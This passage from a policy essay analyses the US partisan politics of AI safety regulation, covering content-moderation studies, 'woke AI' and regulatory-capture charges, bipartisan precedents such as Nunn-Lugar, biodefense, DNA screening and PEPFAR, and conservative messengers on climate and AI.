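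Three months later, senators from both parties largely rejected repeal at a hearing to mark the law's thirtieth anniversary. Lima-Strong (2026) described the debate as "endlessly stuck in the mud", but LaCasse, in *Section 230 at 30*, saw enough agreement at the hearing for a bipartisan bill that would remove some of the protection. The parties agree most on children's safety, but in September House and Senate bills still differed over whether platforms should owe users a duty of care (Roll Call, *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement*, 2026).

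Congress has made one important cut to Section 230, in 2018, when large majorities in both parties removed the law's protection for sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. Democrats and Republicans could agree on the wording because they wanted the same result. Most other limits on the law have come from judges. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts that defend the law, complain that courts have steadily weakened it, most recently in an August 2026 ruling that it protects companies only from being held liable, not from being sued.

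Shared anger at AI companies could stall in the same way if Democrats wanted to stop models from giving discriminatory answers and Republicans wanted to stop them from giving "woke" ones. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon are less vulnerable to this problem because neither party wants models to give that help.

### Do partisans disagree about facts or about removal?

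Content moderation was once a fairly technical job. Companies removed spam, pornography and threats, and few politicians paid attention. It became political as platforms began acting against false claims about elections and COVID-19. By 2022 it was so contentious that, after Republican objections, the Biden administration paused a new board on disinformation three weeks after announcing it.

One explanation for the partisan split over content moderation is that Democrats and Republicans disagree about what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested this against two alternatives. People might want to keep falsehoods that help their own party ("party promotion"), or Democrats and Republicans might differ on whether to remove false material, whichever side it favors (a "preference gap").

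In the summer of 2021, researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each, one that suited the person's own party and one that suited the other party. They told everyone that fact-checkers had found the headlines false, then asked what a social media company should do about them.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
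| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% | +35 |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% | +22 |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% | −36 |

Republicans were equally likely to support removing a headline whichever party it helped. Democrats showed some favoritism: 75% wanted to remove headlines that suited Republicans, and 64% wanted to remove ones that suited Democrats. But even the lower figure is 30 points above the Republican figure, so most of the disagreement comes from different preferences about removal rather than favoritism.

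Respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the fact-checkers' verdicts, and did so more often when the headline suited their party. But even among people who agreed that a headline was false, Appel and colleagues found that Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. These Democrats and Republicans might differ in other ways, but the gap also held for headlines that both parties rated as similarly inaccurate.

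In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found a similar divide with a different design. They asked 2,564 people what to do about posts on subjects including vaccines and Holocaust denial. Most preferred to remove harmful misinformation, and the political affiliation of the person posting made little difference, but Democrats and Republicans disagreed in all four scenarios tested.

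Neither experiment shows where the preference gap comes from. It might reflect lasting differences in values, or voters might have taken their positions from politicians, since Republican leaders have described removal as censorship for years. An older study that Appel and colleagues cite found that Democrats were once the stronger defenders of free speech. This makes the influence of politicians a more likely explanation, because the parties' basic values probably haven't reversed in fifteen years.

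Republicans may also have seen more posts from their own side removed. Appel and colleagues note that misinformation favorable to Republicans is more common on social media, so a rule applied equally to everyone will still affect more Republicans. Researchers described this happening with COVID-19 in a response, published by Tech Policy Press, to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into "tech censorship". The platforms' policies did not target political views, but enforcement fell mostly on vaccine skeptics, who increasingly presented refusal as a civil right, a message that fit conservative politics.

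For AI safety, this means that people can agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about who should have the power to act on the danger. A Republican, for example, can accept the danger and still distrust the officials who would decide what the model may do.

### "Woke AI"

Republicans began applying the censorship complaint to AI before Trump returned to office. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told agencies to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Critics already had an example from that February, when Google's Gemini model produced racially diverse images of historical figures who had been white. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending the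 safety reporting requirement along with the provisions on discrimination.

The US AI Safety Institute tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The following month Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It lets federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI.

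Safety advocates reply that testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack has nothing to do with its political slant. The administration's actions partly support them. The order on woke AI covers the answers models give federal agencies and does not restrict tests for dangerous abilities. The renamed center also kept much of the institute's work, because Trump's July 2025 AI plan called for it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

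But the two subjects are harder to separate inside a company, where developers use similar training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent and to shape how it answers questions about abortion or race. A regulator with broad authority over "harmful" output could use that authority for either purpose. Advocates can reduce suspicion about this by supporting bills that name the dangerous abilities to be tested and leave political speech alone. Biden's order combined the two subjects, which made it easy for Republicans to reject both.

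### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacks also accused the company of using Democratic states such as California to bring in woke AI. Vice President JD Vance had made a milder version of the capture argument in Paris that February, saying governments should be suspicious of large companies that ask for safety regulation.

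An established company might welcome an annual safety audit because its smaller rivals can't afford it. If the audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.025% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 25% for a startup that earns $20 million.

Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law designed to spare startups. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The audit in this example would cost those developers at most 1% of revenue. Advocates can also point out that many people who warn about AI, including academics, own no AI company and would gain nothing from weaker competition. Sacks and other critics of regulation have interests too, since venture capital firms invest in companies that new rules might slow down.

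A revenue threshold addresses only part of the complaint. Requiring government approval before a model's release could still delay a new competitor just as it became large enough to matter, and the leading companies would have the most influence over how the tests work. The complaint is therefore weaker against rules that require companies to publish test results than against a licensing system, and weakest against rules that the leading companies oppose.

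### How far the labels have stuck

By late 2026, few Republican voters seemed to think of AI safety as censorship. In the 2021 experiment, 65% of Republicans called the removal of a false headline censorship, whereas in October 2026, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. This evidence is indirect, because people who want more regulation can still object to a particular rule. Republicans also regarded Anthropic about as well as Democrats did, even though the administration had attacked it more than any other developer.

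Distrust of technology companies has also led some Republican politicians to support oversight. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote an AI monitoring bill together, had both sponsored the Sunset Section 230 Act. The word "woke" also fits AI safety poorly, because its supporters include Elon Musk, who has complained about woke AI himself. By December 2026, the Trump administration was asking frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, about eighteen months after its commerce secretary complained about censorship and regulations.

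The charge of regulatory capture has lasted better. In November 2026, when Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training, Sacks again called it regulatory capture, Axios reported. Politicians can make this argument without denying that AI is dangerous, and it appeals both to people on the left who distrust large companies and to people on the right who distrust regulators. It also became easier to make that autumn, when the heads of the leading AI companies were among the most prominent people asking for a slowdown.

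## Catastrophic risks that kept support from both parties

For decades, Democrats and Republicans in Congress have voted together to reduce several dangers that could kill huge numbers of people. They paid to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, search for asteroids that might hit Earth and stockpile drugs against bioterrorism. These dangers resemble catastrophic AI risk more than net neutrality does, because they are technical and few voters have experienced them. Cooperation has sometimes broken down, and those failures help show what it depended on.

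### Securing Soviet weapons

In November 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up and had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his House counterpart, Les Aspin, tried to add $1 billion in Soviet aid to the defense bill, but Nunn withdrew the plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*, conservative Republicans were the first to oppose it, but Democratic leaders were also accusing President George H. W. Bush of ignoring needs at home. A Democrat had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing those needs.

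A few weeks later Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. The Senate voted 86 to 8 for their bill, and the House passed it by voice vote, as Lugar recalled in an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The law let the Pentagon spend $400 million to help destroy and safeguard Soviet weapons. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that later attacked the program as wasteful, acknowledged that firm opponents of foreign aid had seen its value.

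Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* attributes the first bill's failure largely to a lack of White House support and a perception that the money was humanitarian aid. The second bill cost less, had a Republican coauthor and was clearly about weapons. In the debate, Lugar warned of "a quantum leap in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*). The Soviet Union was also closer to collapse by then. So much changed in a few weeks that it's hard to say how much difference Lugar's name made.

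The program helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads over two decades. Lugar said it ran out around June 2013, by which time Russia no longer wanted to cooperate.

### Two nuclear agreements

Lugar also led the Republicans who voted for New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 strategic warheads each. Brookings noted that few people expected a fight, because American military leaders and nearly every former Republican secretary of state and defense had endorsed the treaty. Senate Republican leaders opposed it anyway. Approval required two-thirds of the senators voting, or 65 of 97, and the treaty passed that December by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor.

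President Obama made large concessions for those votes. Senator Jon Kyl, who had led the successful campaign against a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, obtained a commitment of $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear arsenal and its laboratories, according to The Washington Times (2010). Obama also promised in a letter to support missile defense. When Republicans gained seats in the midterms, a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Kyl still voted against the treaty. Democrats also accepted versions of two Republican amendments, neither of which changed the treaty's text (RFE/RL). The Republican senator Johnny Isakson thanked Lugar and the Democrat John Kerry for an "accommodating process" (Congressional Record (2010)).

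Five years later, no Republican senator supported an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program. Four Democrats joined the Republicans in voting to advance a resolution against it, but they fell two votes short of the 60 they needed (Voteview Blog's *House and Senate Votes on the Iran Agreement*). The House rejected the agreement by 269 to 162, with 25 Democrats opposed (PBS's *House goes on record against Iran nuclear deal*, 2015). The agreement survived because Obama had not submitted it as a treaty. Arms Control Today's *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal* explains that Congress could stop it only by passing a resolution of disapproval with enough votes to override a veto. Obama therefore needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, and there were enough Democrats to provide all 34.

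This procedure gave Obama little reason to bargain with Republicans, but it probably doesn't explain the whole split. Israel's prime minister had campaigned against the agreement, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in March 2015 that the next president could revoke it. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. New START, by contrast, remained in force through Trump's first term and until it expired in February 2026, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

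### Finding asteroids

Planetary defense, the effort to find and deflect asteroids that could hit Earth, has caused much less conflict. In 1998 NASA adopted a goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometer across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. A 2005 law extended this goal to asteroids at least 140 meters across. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman, introduced the House bill behind it and named it after a late Democratic colleague, George Brown.

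NASA missed the law's 2020 deadline. It opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and in 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The next mission, NEO Surveyor, is a $1.2 billion infrared telescope that should find asteroids much faster. NASA must launch it by June 2028, according to The Space Review.

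The Trump administration's 2026 budget request would have cut NASA's planetary science by about a third while raising planetary defense slightly, from $296.7 million to $304.2 million (NASA (2025)). Congress cut planetary science by only about 8% and gave NEO Surveyor, a planetary defense telescope, $300 million instead of the requested $266.3 million (The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*). For fiscal 2027, a committee bill included $283.7 million for the telescope, according to AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists.

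This support may be partly due to timing. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* points out that the administration funded several missions nearing launch, including two unrelated to asteroids. NASA's 2025 plan projected that planetary defense funding would fall to $81 million in fiscal 2028, when most of the work on the telescope would be over. Funding a replacement for the telescope would be a harder test of both parties' support.

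The public supports planetary defense but seldom thinks about it. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and 12% said the same about sending people to the Moon. Though more people prioritize asteroids, neither issue decides elections.

### Biodefense before and after COVID-19

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, after mailed anthrax spores killed five people. The law provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines that had no commercial market. It passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 414 to 2. In 2006 the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act set up an agency to fund late-stage development of such products and supported state health departments and hospitals. Congress renewed that act in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent outbreaks (Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and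 All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025)).

Biodefense also had a bipartisan group outside government. In 2014, Tom Ridge, a Republican former governor, and Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator who had become an independent, founded what is now the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The commission called for a national biodefense strategy, which Congress required in 2016 and the White House published in 2018.

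Many of the preparedness act's provisions expired in September 2023. Senators wanted a broad renewal that also dealt with drug shortages, while House Republicans wanted a narrow one. The House version advanced out of subcommittee along party lines, according to PharmaVoice. Negotiators put a compromise into a large spending bill in December 2024, but Trump and Elon Musk attacked that bill as a whole, and Congress passed a shorter one without the renewal.

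Axios (2024) and the Congressional Research Service both describe a disagreement over drug shortages and the bill's scope. The Paragon Institute, a conservative health-policy group, likewise argued for limiting the renewal to preparedness and response. Many Republicans had also come to believe that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory and that American health agencies had funded dangerous research there. Distrust of the agencies may have made Republicans warier of a broad bill, but there isn't much direct evidence that it did.

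Congress also kept funding several of the main programs after the lapse, which limited the harm. On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, and the Republican Neal Dunn introduced another renewal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026)).

The dispute over the virus's origins gave Republicans their own reasons to care about biosecurity. In May 2025 Trump ordered tighter control of gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, and the White House issued a policy to stop the riskiest experiments in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The order also covered the sale of synthetic DNA, which Democrats had been trying to regulate for years.

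### Screening synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA online and receive it within days. Someone could use this service to assemble a dangerous virus, so responsible suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, though federal law doesn't require them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions (ARI 2026).

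President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a rule that federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. President Trump revoked the order but later called for a stricter version of the DNA rule. He did not revive the order's requirement that AI developers submit safety reports.

DNA synthesis screening probably kept support from both parties partly because the leading DNA suppliers wanted the rule. Screening costs money, which puts suppliers that screen at a disadvantage against those that don't. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also credit shared concern about national security. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018.

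The White House published its new DNA screening rule on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Suppliers must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and buyers who break the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. But privately funded buyers are exempt, and a later president could revise the rule (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

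Closing those gaps takes legislation. Two Democrats led a 2023 bill to make screening mandatory. A conservative Republican, Tom Cotton, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, lead its 2026 successor (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026)). Cotton organized the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders, so even a senator who is fiercely partisan on one danger can work with the other party on another. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a letter, which a conservative-leaning think tank had helped organize, asking Congress to mandate screening (Fortune (2026)). The mandate would place little burden on their own companies, since it would apply to DNA suppliers.

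By mid-November, neither the Cotton–Klobuchar bill nor a similar House bill had passed. But in July the House passed by voice vote a weaker bill that would give NIST $5 million a year to research screening standards. Its Republican floor manager, Brian Babin, assured colleagues that it "does not create a new regulatory regime" (Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026)).

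### How PEPFAR lost its protection

President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, the American program to fight AIDS abroad, in 2003. The House approved it by 375 to 41, and Congress renewed it three times. In recent years it cost more than $6 billion annually, and the government credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

The agreement began to fail in 2023, when Representative Chris Smith, the Republican who had sponsored PEPFAR's previous renewal, accused the Biden administration of using the program to promote abortion. The administration denied it. The program had lost an important supporter over an issue that already divided the parties. Congress extended PEPFAR's authorization only until March 2025, though it kept funding the program.

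President Trump did greater harm to PEPFAR when he froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then dismantled the agency that ran much of that aid. This disrupted HIV services even though Congress had already approved substantial funding (Smart, in *After US aid upheaval, State Department lays out a new global health*). Senate Republicans got the White House to drop a further $400 million cut that July. But a year later, 120 awards for HIV work were about to expire with no concrete replacement, according to Kent (2026), in *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty as financial cliff*. PEPFAR still had supporters in both parties, but they could not make the administration spend the money Congress had approved.

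### Testing the explanations

Six conditions might explain why support from both parties lasted in some cases: few voters follow the issue, no organized group in the United States stands to lose from the policy, politicians known for national security sponsor it, it costs the government little, it has champions in both parties, and an expert agency runs it. The ratings below are rough judgments.

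| Case | Few voters follow it | No organized opponents | Security sponsors | Federal cost | Champions in both parties | Trusted expert agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Aspin plan, 1991 | Partly | Yes | Yes | $1 billion | No | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Nunn–Lugar Act, 1991 | Partly | Yes | Yes | $400 million | Yes | Yes | Passed 86–8 |
| New START, 2010 | Partly | Yes | Yes | $85 billion in side commitments | Yes | Yes | Passed 71–26 |
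| Iran agreement, 2015 | No | No | Disputed | Little | No | Yes | Survived on Democratic votes, then revoked |
| Planetary defense | Yes | Yes | No | About $300 million a year | Yes | Yes | Continues |
| Preparedness act, 2006–2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Billions a year | Yes | Yes | Renewed twice |
| Preparedness act since 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Billions a year | Partly | Disputed | Lapsed, mostly still funded |
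| Mandatory DNA screening | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Small | Yes | Yes | Pending |
| PEPFAR, 2003–2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Billions a year | Yes | Yes | Renewed three times |
| PEPFAR since 2023 | Partly | No | Partly | Billions a year | Weakened | Partly dismantled | Lapsed and cut |

A program doesn't seem to need a small budget to keep bipartisan support, since PEPFAR lasted two decades on billions of dollars a year. It doesn't seem to need security sponsors either, because planetary defense has done well as a civilian science program. Having an expert agency also explains little, since Republicans opposed the Iran agreement even though it relied on international inspectors and government nuclear scientists.

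Champions in both parties look more important. Every success had them, while the Nunn–Aspin plan and the Iran agreement did not. But politicians are more willing to sponsor bills with the other party when the subject is already politically safe, so having champions in both parties could be a result of agreement as much as a cause.

Low salience and the absence of organized opponents are the hardest to separate because they usually occur together. An industry that stands to lose money will pay for advertisements, which bring the issue to voters' attention. The preparedness act comes closest to being a case of high salience without organized opponents. The pandemic had made the subject familiar to everyone and no industry was fighting the renewal as a whole, but the act still lapsed. That suggests salience alone can weaken bipartisan support, although an ordinary dispute over drug shortages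 might have blocked the renewal anyway.

With ten rows and six overlapping conditions, several explanations will always fit. The list of cases also favors successes. Security experts supported the 1999 test ban treaty, but it lost 48 to 51, and including more failures might make some of these conditions look less helpful.

The table also doesn't show whom each program restricts. None of the programs that lasted forced a large American industry to do something it opposed. Nunn–Lugar paid to dismantle another country's weapons, asteroid surveys restrict nobody, and BioShield made the government a customer for drug companies. Mandatory DNA screening would regulate American companies, and Congress still hasn't passed it even though most of the big ones want it.

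### Which conditions AI meets

AI safety has champions in both parties, including John Thune and Amy Klobuchar in the Senate. Testing frontier models would cost the government little compared with PEPFAR. The government already has experts for this work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, the agency both parties trust to test DNA screening. AI also has some national-security backing, since Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the AI task force.

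AI no longer meets the two remaining conditions. Voters now pay it more attention, and the super PAC Leading the Future backs candidates who oppose strict rules. Advocates can't do much about either, but they can choose proposals that give opponents less to oppose, such as funding for testing research or for defenses against AI-assisted attacks. The House's voice vote on DNA standards suggests that bills of this kind can pass easily, though partly because they impose no requirements.

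A government power to block a dangerous model is less like any of the cases in the table. The leading AI companies disagree about how much regulation they want, and some of their investors strongly oppose it. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill will be an early sign of what the next Congress will accept. If its mandate can't pass despite industry support, sponsors from both parties and backing from two administrations, a mandate for frontier AI developers will probably need something these cases lacked, such as strong pressure from voters.

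## Conservative messengers on climate and on AI

Republican champions helped Nunn–Lugar, New START and PEPFAR through Congress. Climate policy lost most of its Republican champions after 2009, and a few conservatives have been trying to recruit new ones ever since. AI safety advocates began a similar effort in 2025. Both efforts assume that Republicans will accept a warning from a fellow Republican that they would dismiss if it came from a Democrat.

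### Why the speaker might matter

A messenger effect occurs when the same words are more or less persuasive depending on who says them. It comes partly from trust, since most people can't check claims about climate models or AI systems and rely on someone who seems to share their values. A speaker from their own side also shows that the group tolerates the view, which matters to people who worry about looking disloyal.

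Speakers also gain credibility by taking a position that could cost them something. Suppose a Republican voter thinks there is a 30% chance that frontier AI is dangerous enough to need binding rules, and then hears a politician ask for them. How far the voter should move depends on how likely that politician was to ask anyway:

new estimate = (30% × chance of asking if the danger is real) ÷ (30% × chance of asking if the danger is real + 70% × chance of asking if it is not)

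The numbers below are invented.

| Who asks for rules | Chance of asking if the danger is real | Chance of asking if it is not | Voter's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| A Republican | 30% | 5% | 72% |
| A Republican whom the voter suspects of taking donors' money to say it | 30% | 25% | 34% |

The Republican in the second row is persuasive because Republicans seldom ask for regulation without a strong reason. In the third row, the voter can think of another reason for the request, so the advantage disappears.

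Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate. Having lost his seat over his position gives him credibility and can make him very convincing to voters, but his defeat also warned other Republican politicians that they might lose their seats for taking the same position.

### Conservative climate groups

When Inglis first reached Congress, all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me", he told The Christian Science Monitor in *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. He began to reconsider after the House Science Committee, on which he sat, took him to see Antarctica and Australia's Great Barrier Reef. In 2012 he started the organization that became republicEn, which tries to persuade conservative voters.

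| Group | Founder and year | Main audience | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| republicEn | Bob Inglis, 2012 | Conservative voters | Argues for a carbon tax, with equal cuts to other taxes |
| ClearPath | Businessman Jay Faison, 2014 | Republicans in Congress | Drafts and promotes policies for nuclear power, carbon capture and other technologies |
| Climate Leadership Council | Ted Halstead, 2017, with former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz | Business and party elders | Proposes a carbon tax that pays the revenue back to households |
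| American Conservation Coalition | Student activist Benji Backer, 2017 | Young conservatives | Organizes local branches around conservation and market-based policies |
| Conservative Climate Caucus | Representative John Curtis, 2021 | House Republicans | Holds briefings and trips without requiring members to back any particular policy |

Groups that asked Republicans for a carbon tax have won little in Congress. ExxonMobil, BP and Shell endorsed the Climate Leadership Council's plan, which would also have removed some existing regulations. But in 2018 the House voted 229 to 180 for a resolution condemning carbon taxes, and only six Republicans opposed it. ClearPath asked for things Republicans already liked, such as the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up nuclear reactor licensing, which passed the Senate 88 to 2. That law might well have passed without ClearPath, since nuclear power has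 its own industry and many Republican supporters.

### An experiment with conservative speakers

In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested how ordinary voters responded to conservative speakers. For one month in 2019, the researchers aimed online videos at conservatives in two competitive congressional districts. Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, spoke about the threat that rising seas pose to military bases. Inglis explained that climate solutions need not mean bigger government (BusinessLIVE, 2021).

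The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. Republicans became several percentage points more likely to understand that climate change is real, harmful and caused by people. *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism*, from Basis, reports a 7-point effect for what appears to be the same campaign, measured against a randomly assigned control group. Basis sells advertising services, so it has an interest in reporting a large effect, but 7 points is consistent with the researchers' description.

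This is a good result for a month of advertising on a subject that had divided the parties for twenty years. Some Democrats moved too, according to The Journalist's Resource, so the conservative speakers did not alienate Democrats. But one survey before the ads and one after can't show how long the change lasted. The ads also combined new speakers with new arguments, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A general who talks about flooded bases, for example, is making a different case from a scientist who talks about temperatures.

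Goldberg and colleagues cautioned that changing people's beliefs does not always change which policies they support. Republicans were also far from pressing politicians to act. Around that time, 22% of them thought global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 83% of Democrats, according to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*.

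### Changing only the speaker

Other experiments come closer to isolating the speaker's effect. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave people corrections from different partisan sources. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest, worked best.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults each discuss a political issue with an AI chatbot, which took the role of a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the person. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them did not change people's views on the issue, compared with talking to one that agreed. It did make them feel less warmly toward their own party and reduced affective polarization by about 7%.

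At least four weeks later, the reduction in affective polarization had disappeared, but people who had met a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still saw the party's members as further from themselves on the issue. This fits the idea that a dissenting speaker can show people that their party holds a wider range of views than they thought, evidently without changing their own minds.

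However, a chatbot is a poor substitute for Inglis. It has no career to lose and no shared history with the listener, so two of the reasons to expect a messenger effect are missing. The conversations also covered many issues on which people already had firm positions, whereas most Republicans have thought much less about frontier AI.

Voters will usually hear a conservative messenger alongside party leaders who disagree. In a 2023 study of 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested how people respond to an argument that conflicts with Donald Trump's or Joe Biden's position. The leaders' positions often moved their supporters more than the arguments did, but hearing those positions didn't make people noticeably less receptive to the arguments. A conservative warning about AI can probably still persuade some voters who know that Trump called the danger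 a hoax, even if they end up less worried than they would have been without his post.

### The 2025 repeal of clean-energy credits

In 2025, climate advocates got an unusually clear test of whether sympathetic Republicans would vote with them. Trump wanted to repeal the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits, although much of the resulting investment had gone to Republican districts. In March, 21 House Republicans led by Andrew Garbarino of New York wrote to defend the credits, warning that abrupt changes would disrupt investment and raise power bills. Four Republican senators, including John Curtis, founder of the Conservative Climate Caucus, sent a similar letter in April.

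Republicans could lose only about three votes in each chamber, so these members had enough votes to block the repeal, but they did not use them. In May the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that sharply cut the credits. The two Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, had not signed the letter and objected mainly to the bill's effect on the deficit. Garbarino missed that vote but supported the final bill in July, as did nearly all the other signatories.

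In the Senate, Curtis, Lisa Murkowski and Jerry Moran voted for the bill, and Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass it. Any one of the three could have defeated it by voting no. The fourth letter writer, Thom Tillis, voted against it, mainly because of cuts to Medicaid.

They did win some changes. Murkowski and the two Republican senators from Iowa helped get wind and solar developers a year to start construction, instead of the 60 days in the House version. Senate leaders also dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

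| Tax credit | What the final law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it after September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels | Ended it after December 31, 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Required construction to start by July 4, 2026, or operation by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and hydropower plants, and batteries | Kept the full credit for projects that start by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
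| Carbon capture | Kept it |

The technologies that did best are largely the ones that ClearPath had promoted to Republicans for a decade. ClearPath may have helped, but powerful companies also backed these technologies, and the Trump administration wanted more nuclear power. Republicans who defended the credits could improve the details of a bill, but almost none of them would block the president's main legislation over climate policy.

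Persuading more voters would probably not have changed those votes. The members already knew the case for the credits and had made it publicly, but they had no way to vote for the credits without voting against Trump's tax cuts.

Senators did get such a choice on AI. The same bill contained a provision to discourage states from regulating AI, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 in a separate vote. The two issues differ in many ways, including the number of Republican governors who wanted to keep their power over AI. But the separate vote let Republican senators oppose this provision while supporting the rest of the bill, so AI safety advocates have good reason to seek separate votes in future.

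### Conservative groups on AI

The Alliance for Secure AI was one of the groups that opposed that provision. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who managed a campaign for the Republican senator John Cornyn, founded it in 2025. The Alliance works with both parties, and its first advertising campaign used different messages for different political audiences. Some of its positions are difficult for Republicans. Steinhauser wants an international agreement with China on AI, and in November 2026 the Alliance joined other nonprofits in suing leading developers to stop them from releasing new models.

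The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, approaches AI from a socially conservative perspective. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology program, argued at a conservative conference in 2025 that racing China could deprive Americans of the kind of family life that makes winning worthwhile. He thus answered the most common Republican argument for speed without disputing that China is a threat. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, announced a $550,000 grant for the Institute for Family Studies' "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project (Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026)).

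The Future of Life Institute had also gathered about 90 people in New Orleans in January, including church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers. The meeting produced a short statement of principles called the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Institute for Family Studies describes in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

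In March, the Heritage Foundation and several family-policy groups joined the Institute for Family Studies in a coalition called Alliance for a Better Future. The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and advertising for AI safeguards, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its launch video featured parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots (Institute for Family Studies). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) classes the coalition as pro-AI and an ally of the industry's super PAC. That classification is hard to reconcile with the coalition's launch or its spending in support of Mike Rogers, who had called for a slowdown.

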